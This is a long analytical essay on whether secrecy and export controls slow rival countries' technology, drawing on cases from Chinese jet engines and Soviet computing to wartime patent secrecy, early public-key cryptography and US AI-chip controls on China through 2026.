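Even willing instruction may not be enough to transfer manufacturing skill. In 1975 Rolls-Royce sold China its Spey fighter engine and a licence to manufacture it. Chinese workers assembled and tested a few engines within about five years, but China did not put a fully domestic version into production until the early 2000s. Lack of money and demand held the project back for part of that time. But Rolls-Royce had sold China the drawings, so secrecy about them cannot explain a delay of more than twenty years.

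China's own WS-10 also had a poor start. Early versions were much worse than the Russian engine they were meant to replace, according to Warrior Maven's *China's Air Force Is Powerful, but There Is One Giant Problem*. Engineers learn from such failures, and the established manufacturers have decades of records of them. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reported that Chinese engine researchers said they needed data from more tests before they could proceed. A spy could steal some of a competitor's data, but much of it would be specific to that competitor's alloys and furnaces.

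### Complexity, controls and the Chinese lag

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2018) generalise from cases like this, arguing that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany answered Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, with comparable ships. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, although it had probably stolen information about them. Many scholars had assumed that followers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader paid to invent, and that globalisation and computer hacking make the copying easier.

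They explain the difference by the number of small things that can go wrong. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 errors per thousand lines. A fighter's software runs to millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 errors. Engines have even less room for error. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they point out that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. A copy that is nearly right may be useless, and the copyist can't tell from the original drawings which small difference is causing the trouble.

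Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues formally responded to Gilli and Gilli's article in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019). *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critique in The Diplomat, argues that Gilli and Gilli leave out law and trade. It says that export controls stop companies and third countries from selling to China, and that patents and other intellectual property law limit China's access to industrial techniques. It also says that governments wrote treaties against the spread of weapons because technical difficulty alone was not enough to stop it, and that Gilli and Gilli neglect the arms trade, which can spread technology without any copying.

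This objection concerns the difference between lag and delay. If complexity alone held China back, its engines would have been just as late without export controls. If the controls caused much of the lag, Gilli and Gilli are attributing to complexity a delay that governments caused. Their two cases cannot settle this, because Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial countries when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China was not when it began work on modern engines.

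A 2014 statement to a US congressional commission, USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, gives foreign technology much more weight. It attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign components and know-how, obtained through trade and espionage. This contradicts the claim that imitation saves nothing. But it fits the engine case fairly well, because stolen designs become useful only once a country's factories can build from them. Espionage may have helped China's engine makers little in the 1990s and a good deal more twenty years later.

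Controls probably caused some of the lag. After 1989 the United States and European countries stopped selling arms to China, which cut it off from the best engine makers. Russia sold China finished engines instead, which may have made it less urgent for China to develop its own. Judging by its experience with the Spey, China would probably still have needed many years to master a second engine licensed from the West in the 1990s. Controls seem likely to account for only a few years of a lag of two decades or more, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

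By 2025 the lag had narrowed. China was building its main fighters, including the J-20, with versions of the WS-10. It had also flown the J-20 with the more powerful WS-15, which is meant to compete with the engine in service on the American F-22 since 2005. Observers outside China disagreed about how far the WS-15 had moved from testing into regular use. China also publishes little about how long its engines last between overhauls, and its earlier engines did badly on that measure.

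Civil aviation was further behind. China's C919 airliner depended on an engine from a joint venture of American and French companies, and the Chinese replacement was still in testing. In May 2025 the United States suspended export licences for these engines, then restored them in July as part of a trade settlement. A long embargo could have stopped production of the airliner, at least until the Chinese engine was ready. Withholding finished engines gives a government immediate leverage, which withholding the drawings does not, but it also gives the buyer a strong reason to finish developing its own engine.

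### Soviet theory and American stealth

The theory used to design stealth aircraft was published in the Soviet Union, but the United States used it first. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book in Moscow on how waves scatter from the edges of objects. Soviet officials apparently saw no military value in it. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed, used it to improve a computer program that predicted how much radar energy an aircraft would reflect. Lockheed flew a small stealth demonstrator in 1977 and the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, in 1981.

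One could use this case to argue for classifying basic science, since the Soviet Union gave its main rival a useful theory and got nothing in return. But it is uncertain how much time the book saved. The American mathematician Joseph Keller had published a related theory by 1962, and Lockheed's engineers were already writing their program when Overholser found Ufimtsev's work. Without it, they would probably have needed more trial and error with models, and their first designs might have been less stealthy. That could have delayed them by months or perhaps a few years.

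Soviet aircraft designers could have read Ufimtsev's book nine years before the translation appeared. By most accounts they showed little interest, and they had weaker computers for the calculations. The United States kept the F-117 secret until 1988, but Ufimtsev's equations stayed in print throughout. Russia did not put its own stealth fighter, the Su-57, into service until 2020.

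## What secrecy costs the country that keeps it

A country that keeps its results secret avoids helping a rival the way Ufimtsev's book did, but its own scientists repeat each other's work, get less criticism and miss results they could have built on. The time they lose reduces the lead that the country gains from secrecy.

### How secrecy slows research

Science advances mostly in small steps that other people check and build on. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, explains that scientists share much of this work in conversation. In an open laboratory, one well-connected person often picks up news from outside and passes it on to colleagues. Classified laboratories seem to have nobody like this, and their scientists learn of outside work mostly from written reports. Need-to-know rules may also stop a scientist from discussing a problem with another group that could help.

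Germany's secrecy rules may have kept Walther Bothe from learning that his graphite contained boron, and Soviet rules may have kept Andrei Sakharov from seeing an idea that Klaus Fuchs had already passed to Moscow.

Secrecy can also drive scientists away. In 1970 the Defense Science Board task force reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people, partly because the laboratories were isolated from other scientists. One member predicted that if this continued for ten years, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. But the Vietnam War had also made military work unpopular at universities, so secrecy was probably not the main cause.

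The losses from secrecy are hardest to count when they occur in fields far from the classified research. Long-distance communication grew out of Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs, a connection no official would have expected. If a government had classified those experiments, nobody would have known what later inventions were lost.

### Gross's study of wartime patents

The best measurements of these losses come from American patents. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies what happened to the inventions and the companies behind them.

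Reviewers from four wartime agencies read patent applications that examiners thought relevant to defence. A single agency could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one. Inventors had no right of appeal and faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. Army lawyers counted 11,182 orders by mid-June 1945, and Gross puts the final total at about 11,200, roughly one for every 25 patent filings. In the peak year for radar, the orders covered 61 percent of the radar applications that later became patents. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted almost all the orders, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

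Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for longer. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones about one and a half times as often as the average patent.

He therefore used the sudden end of the programme, which meant that an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, including about 13,100 that officials had reviewed but left open. If secrecy did harm, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones.

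| Year filed | Extra wait for a secret patent | Chance of later citation, compared with reviewed patents left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | 6.5 points lower |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | 3.9 points lower |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | 1.7 points lower |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | 2.1 points higher |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | 0.4 points higher |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | 6.4 points higher |

The waits cover all secret patents. The citation figures combine two of Gross's estimates and cover only inventors without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid for much of the wartime research. Between 1940 and 1945, the chance that their secret patents were cited rose by about 13 percentage points relative to comparable open patents. The average patent in this group had an 86 percent chance of being cited at all. The figures for single years are imprecise, and 1944 does not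 fit the pattern.

Secrecy affected whether a patent received one or two citations, but not whether it received many. It therefore seems to have kept the few people who would have built on minor inventions from doing so, while the most important inventions were used anyway. The citation gap was largest among patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded, so people started building on the secret inventions late rather than forgetting them.

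Gross found no loss of citations among OSRD contractors. These firms could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, and the government paid for their work. Most of the losses Gross found were among firms outside the war effort, so secrecy may have slowed American industry without slowing weapons development.

He also measured the damage in three other ways:

- Firms stopped patenting in the affected fields. After the war, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there than one with almost no secret applications. The effect was larger for small firms and lasted until at least 1960. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents.
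- Chemical products reached the market late. Gross searched five catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms. About 10 percent of the ordinary terms appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had gone. Another company may have sold something similar in the meantime.
- New words spread less. Terms from early secret patents turned up in fewer later patent titles than terms from late ones, but fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents at all.

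Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Patent examiners added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but doesn't show that one inventor had read about the other. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so some of the earliest follow-on work is missing from the data. Gross's estimate also depends on officials having applied the same standard throughout the war. The share of reviewed applications that they made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If the increase means that officials became less selective, Gross has probably underestimated the harm.

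He also cannot say how much American technology lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests the total loss was limited, but he had no similar fields without secrecy to compare them with.

Gross concludes that the secrecy orders kept technology out of public view. Words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books after the government lifted the orders in 1945, while words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump. He did not measure what German or Japanese engineers knew. They could have made the same inventions independently, obtained them from spies or had no use for them. His study therefore measures part of the harm to the country that kept the secrets, but not any delay to its rivals.

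### How long cryptographic secrets lasted

How long a secret lasts can be measured more directly in cryptography, because government researchers dated their secret papers and outsiders later published the same results.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that they could do without one. His scheme was theoretical, but Cocks (1973) suggested a practical version in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends the product to the other person, who uses it to encode the message. Decoding requires the original primes, which are very hard to recover from a large product.

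Their colleague Malcolm Williamson found other methods in 1974. The one in his paper *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* requires sending three bits for every bit of the message, compared with two for Cocks's. People outside GCHQ published the main ideas in 1976 and 1977, and GCHQ acknowledged its own work in 1997. It later published two of Ellis's papers from 1970, as The Aperiodical reported in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

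The fourth secret was a way of breaking codes. In about 1974 IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted as a national standard in 1977. Its designers already knew a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has two messages with a known difference encoded under the same key, and then follows the difference through the cipher. This works because the key drops out of the comparison:

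(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages, *k* is a piece of the key, and ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. DES then passes each piece through a lookup table, and some differences come out of the table more often than others. The attacker can work out the key by following the likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how IBM's designers defended DES against differential cryptanalysis. For any input difference, they allowed at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to produce the same output difference. As a result, the best published version of the attack needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept its design rules secret because they would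 have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

| Secret result | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 to 7 years |
| A method using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
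| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years |

The task force's guess that a tightly held secret lasts five years falls in the middle of these intervals, but four cases are too few to test it. The last interval would be longer if the NSA had known the attack before IBM did. Counting to 1988, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began the work, would make it 14 years.

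The intervals differ mainly because GCHQ's problem was public and IBM's was not. Anyone who wanted strangers to communicate safely by computer could see that delivering keys was a nuisance, and solving that problem took some mathematics but no special equipment. Outsiders looking for weaknesses in DES, by contrast, were studying a cipher that IBM had already strengthened against the attack they had not yet found. Some of them worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published tables, but not the reason for them. Biham and Shamir (1993) say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the first version of their attack came from studying FEAL, a weaker Japanese cipher. The secret might have lasted longer if everyone had used ciphers as strong as DES.

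GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea for public-key encryption to Cocks's method. Outsiders found an equivalent method about a year after the idea was first published. It probably helped that far more mathematicians could read about the problem. In December 1977 GCHQ was still considering uses for its invention, and people there worried that an impostor could send false messages. The published methods became a basis for secure commerce on the internet, to which GCHQ's secret papers contributed nothing.

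Withholding differential cryptanalysis did a different kind of harm, because designers who didn't know the attack kept producing ciphers that were vulnerable to it. Biham and Shamir used it against Khafre, LOKI and REDOC-II, in some cases only in shortened versions, and against Snefru, a Xerox method for producing digital fingerprints of messages. American eavesdroppers would have benefited if foreign governments had used such weak designs, but American companies could have used them too. IBM's silence also made many people suspect a hidden weakness in DES, when IBM was actually concealing the cipher's resistance to the attack.

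All of these intervals measure how long researchers working in the open took to find the methods. Soviet codebreakers didn't publish their results, so they may have found any of these methods earlier or never found it.

### The task force's examples of openness

The Defense Science Board's task force claimed, without offering data, that openness had put the United States further ahead in microwave electronics and computers and had also helped with reactors and transistors.

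It wrote that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers was "uniformly and greatly raised" after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research. Quist repeats the claim, but only as something that "was said to be" so. Gross's results give the claim some indirect support. Between 1942 and 1944, officials made secret about a quarter to a third of the patents in the category that includes computers, communications and radar, and people used the words from secret patents much more after the war. Releasing the research therefore probably helped American engineers.

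But openness also helped foreign engineers. In 1946 Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended lectures in Philadelphia on the new American computers, and in 1949 his team completed one of the first practical computers with a stored program. The United States also came out of the war with undamaged factories and a government willing to spend heavily on electronics, and its lead might have grown for those reasons alone.

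For reactors, the evidence is mostly about timing. The task force said that work on peaceful reactors accelerated remarkably after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. This fits the Atomic Energy Commission's 1953 admission that withholding reactor data would slow American progress. However, Congress changed the law in 1954 to let private companies own reactors, which would have increased the work even if the data had stayed secret. The task force also said that progress accelerated abroad, so the American lead may not have grown.

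The transistor claim is weaker because the research was essentially open, so no one could study the effects of releasing it. The task force only thought it "highly questionable" that the technology would have done as well in secret. That seems right, since Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor in 1947, shared it with other companies, and many of them improved it. One licence went to the Japanese company that became Sony, which used the transistor to make a successful radio and competed with American manufacturers.

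The four examples make it fairly likely that openness speeds up a field, but they don't show that it increases the leader's advantage. If publication saves the leader two years and the rival three, both countries have better technology, but the leader's lead shrinks by a year. The task force might still prefer that outcome, since it cared about American progress as well as the lead over the Soviet Union.

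### Laser fusion

In laser fusion, scientists use lasers to compress a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The United States classified much of this research because some of the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb. Groups in Japan and Germany published work on similar targets. American scientists could read these papers but couldn't always discuss their own results.

Between 1993 and 1997, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released most of the field's classified work as part of a broader policy of openness. Laser fusion researchers were among those who had wanted the release, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

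Secrecy seems to have done harm in this case while protecting little, since foreign groups had already published on the subject. But nobody seems to have measured how much faster American research went after the release. The United States also kept its lead. In December 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target. The facility cost billions of dollars, and such an experiment may depend more on money than on conversation with foreign colleagues. Some of the foreign papers also covered less than the American secrets did, so other countries may still have learned something new from the release.

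### Secrets that few outsiders could have used

Defenders of classification can reply that many secrets do almost no harm to the country that keeps them. Hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory can use the exact shape of a bomb component, so keeping it secret deprives few people of anything. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, accepts part of this argument, noting that during O'Leary's reforms there was plenty of classified material that nobody wanted. Gross's results for OSRD contractors also fit this argument, because the people best able to use a military invention were often allowed to see it.

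The government has used a similar argument against inventors who asked for compensation. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the defence agencies said that a secrecy order caused no loss if the inventor meant to sell only to the government and the government didn't buy. Since 1945 inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand secrecy orders that the armed services had requested. The committee found that few claims were settled promptly without a lawsuit, which may have discouraged many inventors from filing, so the small number of claims doesn't show that the orders did little harm.

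The argument depends on officials knowing who could use an invention, and they sometimes get this wrong. In November 1963 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing magnetic tiles, which the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 military aircraft. In 1970 the company told the Air Force that the material would be ideal for some commercial work, such as designing antennas and building test chambers that do not reflect radio waves. By then Conductron also had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap tiles. The Air Force could destroy them only in a blast furnace, which would then have become classified because molten metal would have stuck to its walls.

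The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on Conductron's patent application stayed in force until February 1975, so the company was still waiting for a patent four and a half years later.

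## Cold War controls on computer exports

Export controls can keep a rival short of computers even if some shipments get through, because the rival has to make or buy every machine and replace it when it wears out. A stolen secret, by contrast, has to reach a rival only once, as when Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the implosion bomb.

The computer industry shows the difference between selling knowledge and selling machines, because it sells both. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), Soviet engineers who obtained an American microprocessor would need one to four years to reverse-engineer it, and would then have to manufacture it. If they obtained an American program, a novice could start copying it immediately. Equipment for making chips is more sensitive than either, because the buyer of a chip factory can make new chips every year.

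### CoCom and its limits

The United States made the best computers but was not the only country making them, so it needed its allies' help to keep computers from communist countries. In 1949 the Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which agreed on lists of goods to withhold. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding with no treaty behind it. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled how the first buyer resold goods, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. CoCom began restricting computers in 1958 and lasted until 1994.

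A company that wanted to sell a computer to Moscow applied to its own government for a licence. Machines above CoCom's performance limit needed a special exception. In July 1984, CoCom raised the limit by half, to a "processing data rate" of 48, according to the press report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. The new limit probably allowed some models of IBM's 4300 series. CoCom also widened its embargo on designs and blueprints for making computers.

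The US government had made a similar trade-off ten years earlier. Gus Weiss, who led the government study behind it, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that the Soviet Union had little foreign currency and would probably spend it on the most powerful computers. Those were the most dangerous to sell, because they could do nuclear weapons calculations and break codes. In March 1974 President Nixon accepted the study's advice to raise the limit moderately, restrict the sale of technology and ban exports of the largest machines.

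A limit has to rise because a fixed one gets stricter every year. Suppose the best computers double in speed every three years, and CoCom sets its limit at a quarter of the best machine's speed. Six years later, the same limit is a sixteenth of the best speed and may block exports of ordinary office computers. The allies then lose sales without protecting much. The historian Frank Cain explains in *Computers and the Cold War* that the Americans let Britain sell its slower computers to the East to keep Britain in CoCom.

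### How far behind the Soviet Union was

Estimates of the Soviet lag depend on what they compare. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) mainly covers output and machine types, while the 1985 assessment compared the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* covers a broader intelligence estimate of military technology.

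| Period | Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | CIA, 1971 | At least 3 years | Start of computer production |
| Early 1970s | Weiss | More than 10 years | Computers and microelectronics in general |
| 1975 | CIA, 1971 | About 11 years | Planned Soviet data-processing computers and the American originals of 1964 |
| About 1983 | CIA | About 5 years, but up to 15 in parts of computing | Technology for future military systems |
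| 1984 | CIA, 1985 | 3 to 5 years for memory chips, 4 to 6 for microprocessors, 7 to 8 for mainframes, about 10 for the best disk drives | First deliveries |

These rows don't form a single series. In about 1983, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies but remained furthest behind in several areas, including parts of computing. In 1985, the CIA expected the computing lag to grow by another one to three years by 1986. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

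Comparing dates of first delivery understates the Soviet lag, because a product counts as soon as one customer has it. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and value for money added about four years to the lag in mainframes. In 1970 the Soviet Union built about 800 computers and the United States about 16,000. The Soviet figure is rough because the analysts pieced it together from fragmentary reports, but no plausible correction would eliminate a twentyfold difference.

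### Copying the System/360

In the 1960s Soviet factories made many types of computer that couldn't run each other's programs. Machines of the same model sometimes differed too, because workers wired them partly by hand. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of large and small computers that could share programs. Soviet planners decided to copy it in a series called Ryad, hoping to save years of design work and use IBM's huge library of software.

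Accounts differ on when the Soviets made this decision. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet scientist leaked it about ten years earlier, while the official Soviet history dated it to December 1969. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes a 1966 institute report on the merits of the IBM series.

In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months, the Soviet government made foreign computers part of its plans and moved resources away from its own designs. In *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis, Cappiello (2010) argues that this tied Soviet progress to Western decisions and widened the gap with the West. If she is right, looser controls contributed to the Soviet lag by encouraging dependence. But if the leak and the 1966 report are what they seem, Soviet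 officials were already considering the copy before the rules changed.

Copying guarantees some lag, since engineers can't copy a machine before it exists. The nine Soviet microprocessors that the CIA matched to American originals came three to seven years after them. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister who had helped start the Ryad project, said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." Designing computers domestically wasn't obviously faster, though. The best Soviet-designed computer of the 1960s, the BESM-6, had a small memory, unreliable tape drives and slow printers, and its factory had built only 32 by the end of 1970.

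Soviet factories had to build the Ryad computers, which were copies of IBM's System/360. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) inferred that the Soviets had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but predicted a few hundred. Even 3,000 small Ryads would need 50 to 60 million integrated circuits a year. The country had made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces wanted many of those. The computers also needed about 10,000 magnetic disk units, and Soviet factories made almost none. The Soviets may have secretly obtained some embargoed System/360 machines, which the CIA thought had probably saved time on the prototypes but not on moving from the laboratory to mass production.

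IBM's programs were also harder to adapt than planners had expected. One Ryad model cost nearly three times as much as the older Minsk-32, so the Minsk factory kept making the Minsk-32. According to *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), when Ryads reached customers in some numbers, they were backward by Western standards but still important to the economy.

### The Farewell documents

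In July 1981 President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan that the French had a source inside the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The source, Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, assessed stolen technology for the KGB and had photographed about 4,000 documents. The documents described Line X, the KGB section that collected Western science and technology, and named more than 200 of its officers.

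Some of Line X's methods were simple. Leading figures in the Soviet computer industry once got American visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip company to the trip, which left the Pentagon no time to object. Line X also ordered an embargoed computer through a dummy company, but American officials intercepted the crate and filled it with sandbags.

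The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. The first, run for the weapons industries, collected documents and single machines to copy, and had a budget of about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year. It obtained an American memory-chip tester, for instance, whose design saved Soviet engineers several hundred person-years of work. The second diverted larger numbers of goods from trade for use on production lines. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

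This second programme is good evidence that the controls got in the way, because dummy companies would not have been needed to buy goods that were freely on sale. It is also evidence that a lot got past the controls. The Pentagon reported that Soviet collectors met only about a third of the weapons industries' requests each year, in full or in part, and took this as a sign that Western countermeasures worked. Weiss says that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its own requests. The figures cover different sets of requests, and neither shows whether the rest went unmet because of export controls, good security or lack of time.

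Weiss proposed in January 1982 that the CIA use the Soviet shopping list to supply goods that would later fail. By his account, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. He believed the scheme would work even if the Soviets found out, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. He doesn't estimate how much time the Soviets lost, and he had reason to judge the scheme favorably because it was his idea.

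### Controls or central planning

The Soviet Union bought a few complete factories. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The plant could in principle make 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA's 1985 assessment attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment. This is one factory during its start-up, but its output fell short even though no embargo had blocked the sale.

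The assessment lists many other reasons for the Soviet lag, and export controls are not among them. Central planners couldn't adjust quickly when a design changed. Managers earned little by taking risks on new products, and they sacrificed quality to meet production quotas. Design institutes produced computers that factories had to redesign. Secrecy also led Soviet institutes to duplicate each other's work, and officials worried that too many computers would weaken their control over information. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* also finds that Soviet computing had long differed from the West's in its institutions and uses.

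Two further comparisons suggest that most of the Soviet lag in computing had domestic causes. In 1971 the CIA counted Soviet typewriters among the most archaic in the world, although typewriter technology was not a strategic secret. Bulgaria, which also had a planned economy and faced the same embargo, began making a large disk drive four years before the Soviet Union announced one. The Soviet drive came about ten years after the American original, so about four of those years must have another cause, unless Bulgaria was better at getting around the controls.

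The case for the controls is strongest for supercomputers. An American company delivered the first commercial one in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet equivalent before 1985. A few would have made a real difference, and the Soviet Union could probably have afforded them. If the Americans had been willing to sell, Soviet scientists might have been using one by the late 1970s. If so, the embargo caused most of the Soviet lag of nine years or more in using supercomputers, though perhaps little of the lag in building them. The CIA was fairly confident that the lack of fast computers had cancelled, delayed or weakened some military systems, such as missile defences. However, it rarely found a particular weapons programme delayed by the lack of a computer, and Soviet designers made up for unreliable computers by putting three in each long-range missile.

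The effect of controls on chipmaking equipment is harder to judge. In 1971 the CIA reported that CoCom and American rules had so far denied Moscow the means to mass-produce integrated circuits. In 1973 a shortage of good circuits was one of the main things delaying Ryad, although a good deal of Western equipment had reached the Soviet Union by then. More equipment would probably have helped, but the experience at Yerevan makes it hard to believe that Soviet factories would have used it as well as American ones did.

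A better test would track the Soviet lag in several types of computer before and after CoCom freed some and kept others under embargo. If the controls were the main cause, the lag should have shrunk faster for the freed machines. If central planning was the main cause, both groups should have stayed about equally far behind. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Without it, the existing evidence suggests that domestic problems caused the general shortage of computers and that the embargo caused the lack of supercomputers. The Soviet Union had bought only about 200 Western computers by 1973 and could never have imported the many thousands its economy needed.

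### What carries over to China

ChinaTalk concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" and treats it as a guide to the current controls on AI chips. The comparison holds in some respects. A company that trains large AI models needs thousands of chips and has to replace them as better ones appear, so one smuggled sample is of little use. Like CoCom's controls, the American chip rules use performance thresholds that go out of date, and they depend on allies that make some of the essential equipment.

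China is a very different rival from the Soviet Union, though. In 1972 the Soviet Union made about 1,300 computers, mostly for scientists. China is the world's largest manufacturer of electronics, and many of its companies compete for customers at home and abroad. American chipmakers told the CIA that they had learned much of what they knew about avoiding defects from large production runs, because faults show up quickly when a factory makes millions of chips. Soviet factories made too few chips to learn this way, but Chinese factories make enough ordinary chips to do so.

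Most of the domestic causes on the CIA's list are therefore much weaker in China, so controls may account for a larger share of any Chinese lag than they did of the Soviet one. China is also better able to shorten the delay by developing its own equipment, and its chipmakers have more reason to buy that equipment when they can't import better. The controls also cost exporters more. Weiss expected American computer companies to lose little by staying out of the Soviet market, whereas China is one of the world's largest chip markets.

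## Export controls on AI chips and China's supply of computing power

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and the H200 is an older but still powerful model. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) and South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals* reported his remarks. Yet by May his department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

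American rules were therefore not the only thing keeping these chips out of China. The controls work by reducing China's compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. How much they reduce it depends on what Chinese companies can still buy, smuggle, rent or make.

### What the rules restrict

For finished chips, the rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the latest rule, explains the calculation, which amounts to

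TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

For example, Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A chip usually runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so a manufacturer can't lower the score much by quoting the speed at a different precision.

The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. If a factory can produce processors but can't get HBM, its chips will sit idle much of the time because data reaches them too slowly.

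The rules also restrict chipmaking tools, especially lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

Finally, the rules restrict services. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and since November 2026 the United States has also tried to stop foreign data centres from renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

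Many of these goods come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands. The United States claims authority over some of them because their makers use American technology, so it depends less on its allies' consent than it did under CoCom during the Cold War.

### The changes from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the strongest AI chips, for tools and for American help to advanced Chinese factories |
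| October 2023 | A stricter chip test, which also covers Chinese companies' purchases abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM, more tools and more foreign-made goods |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the "diffusion rule", and customer checks by chip factories |
| April 2025 | A block on Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | A promise not to enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | A decision to allow H20 sales again |
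| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 |
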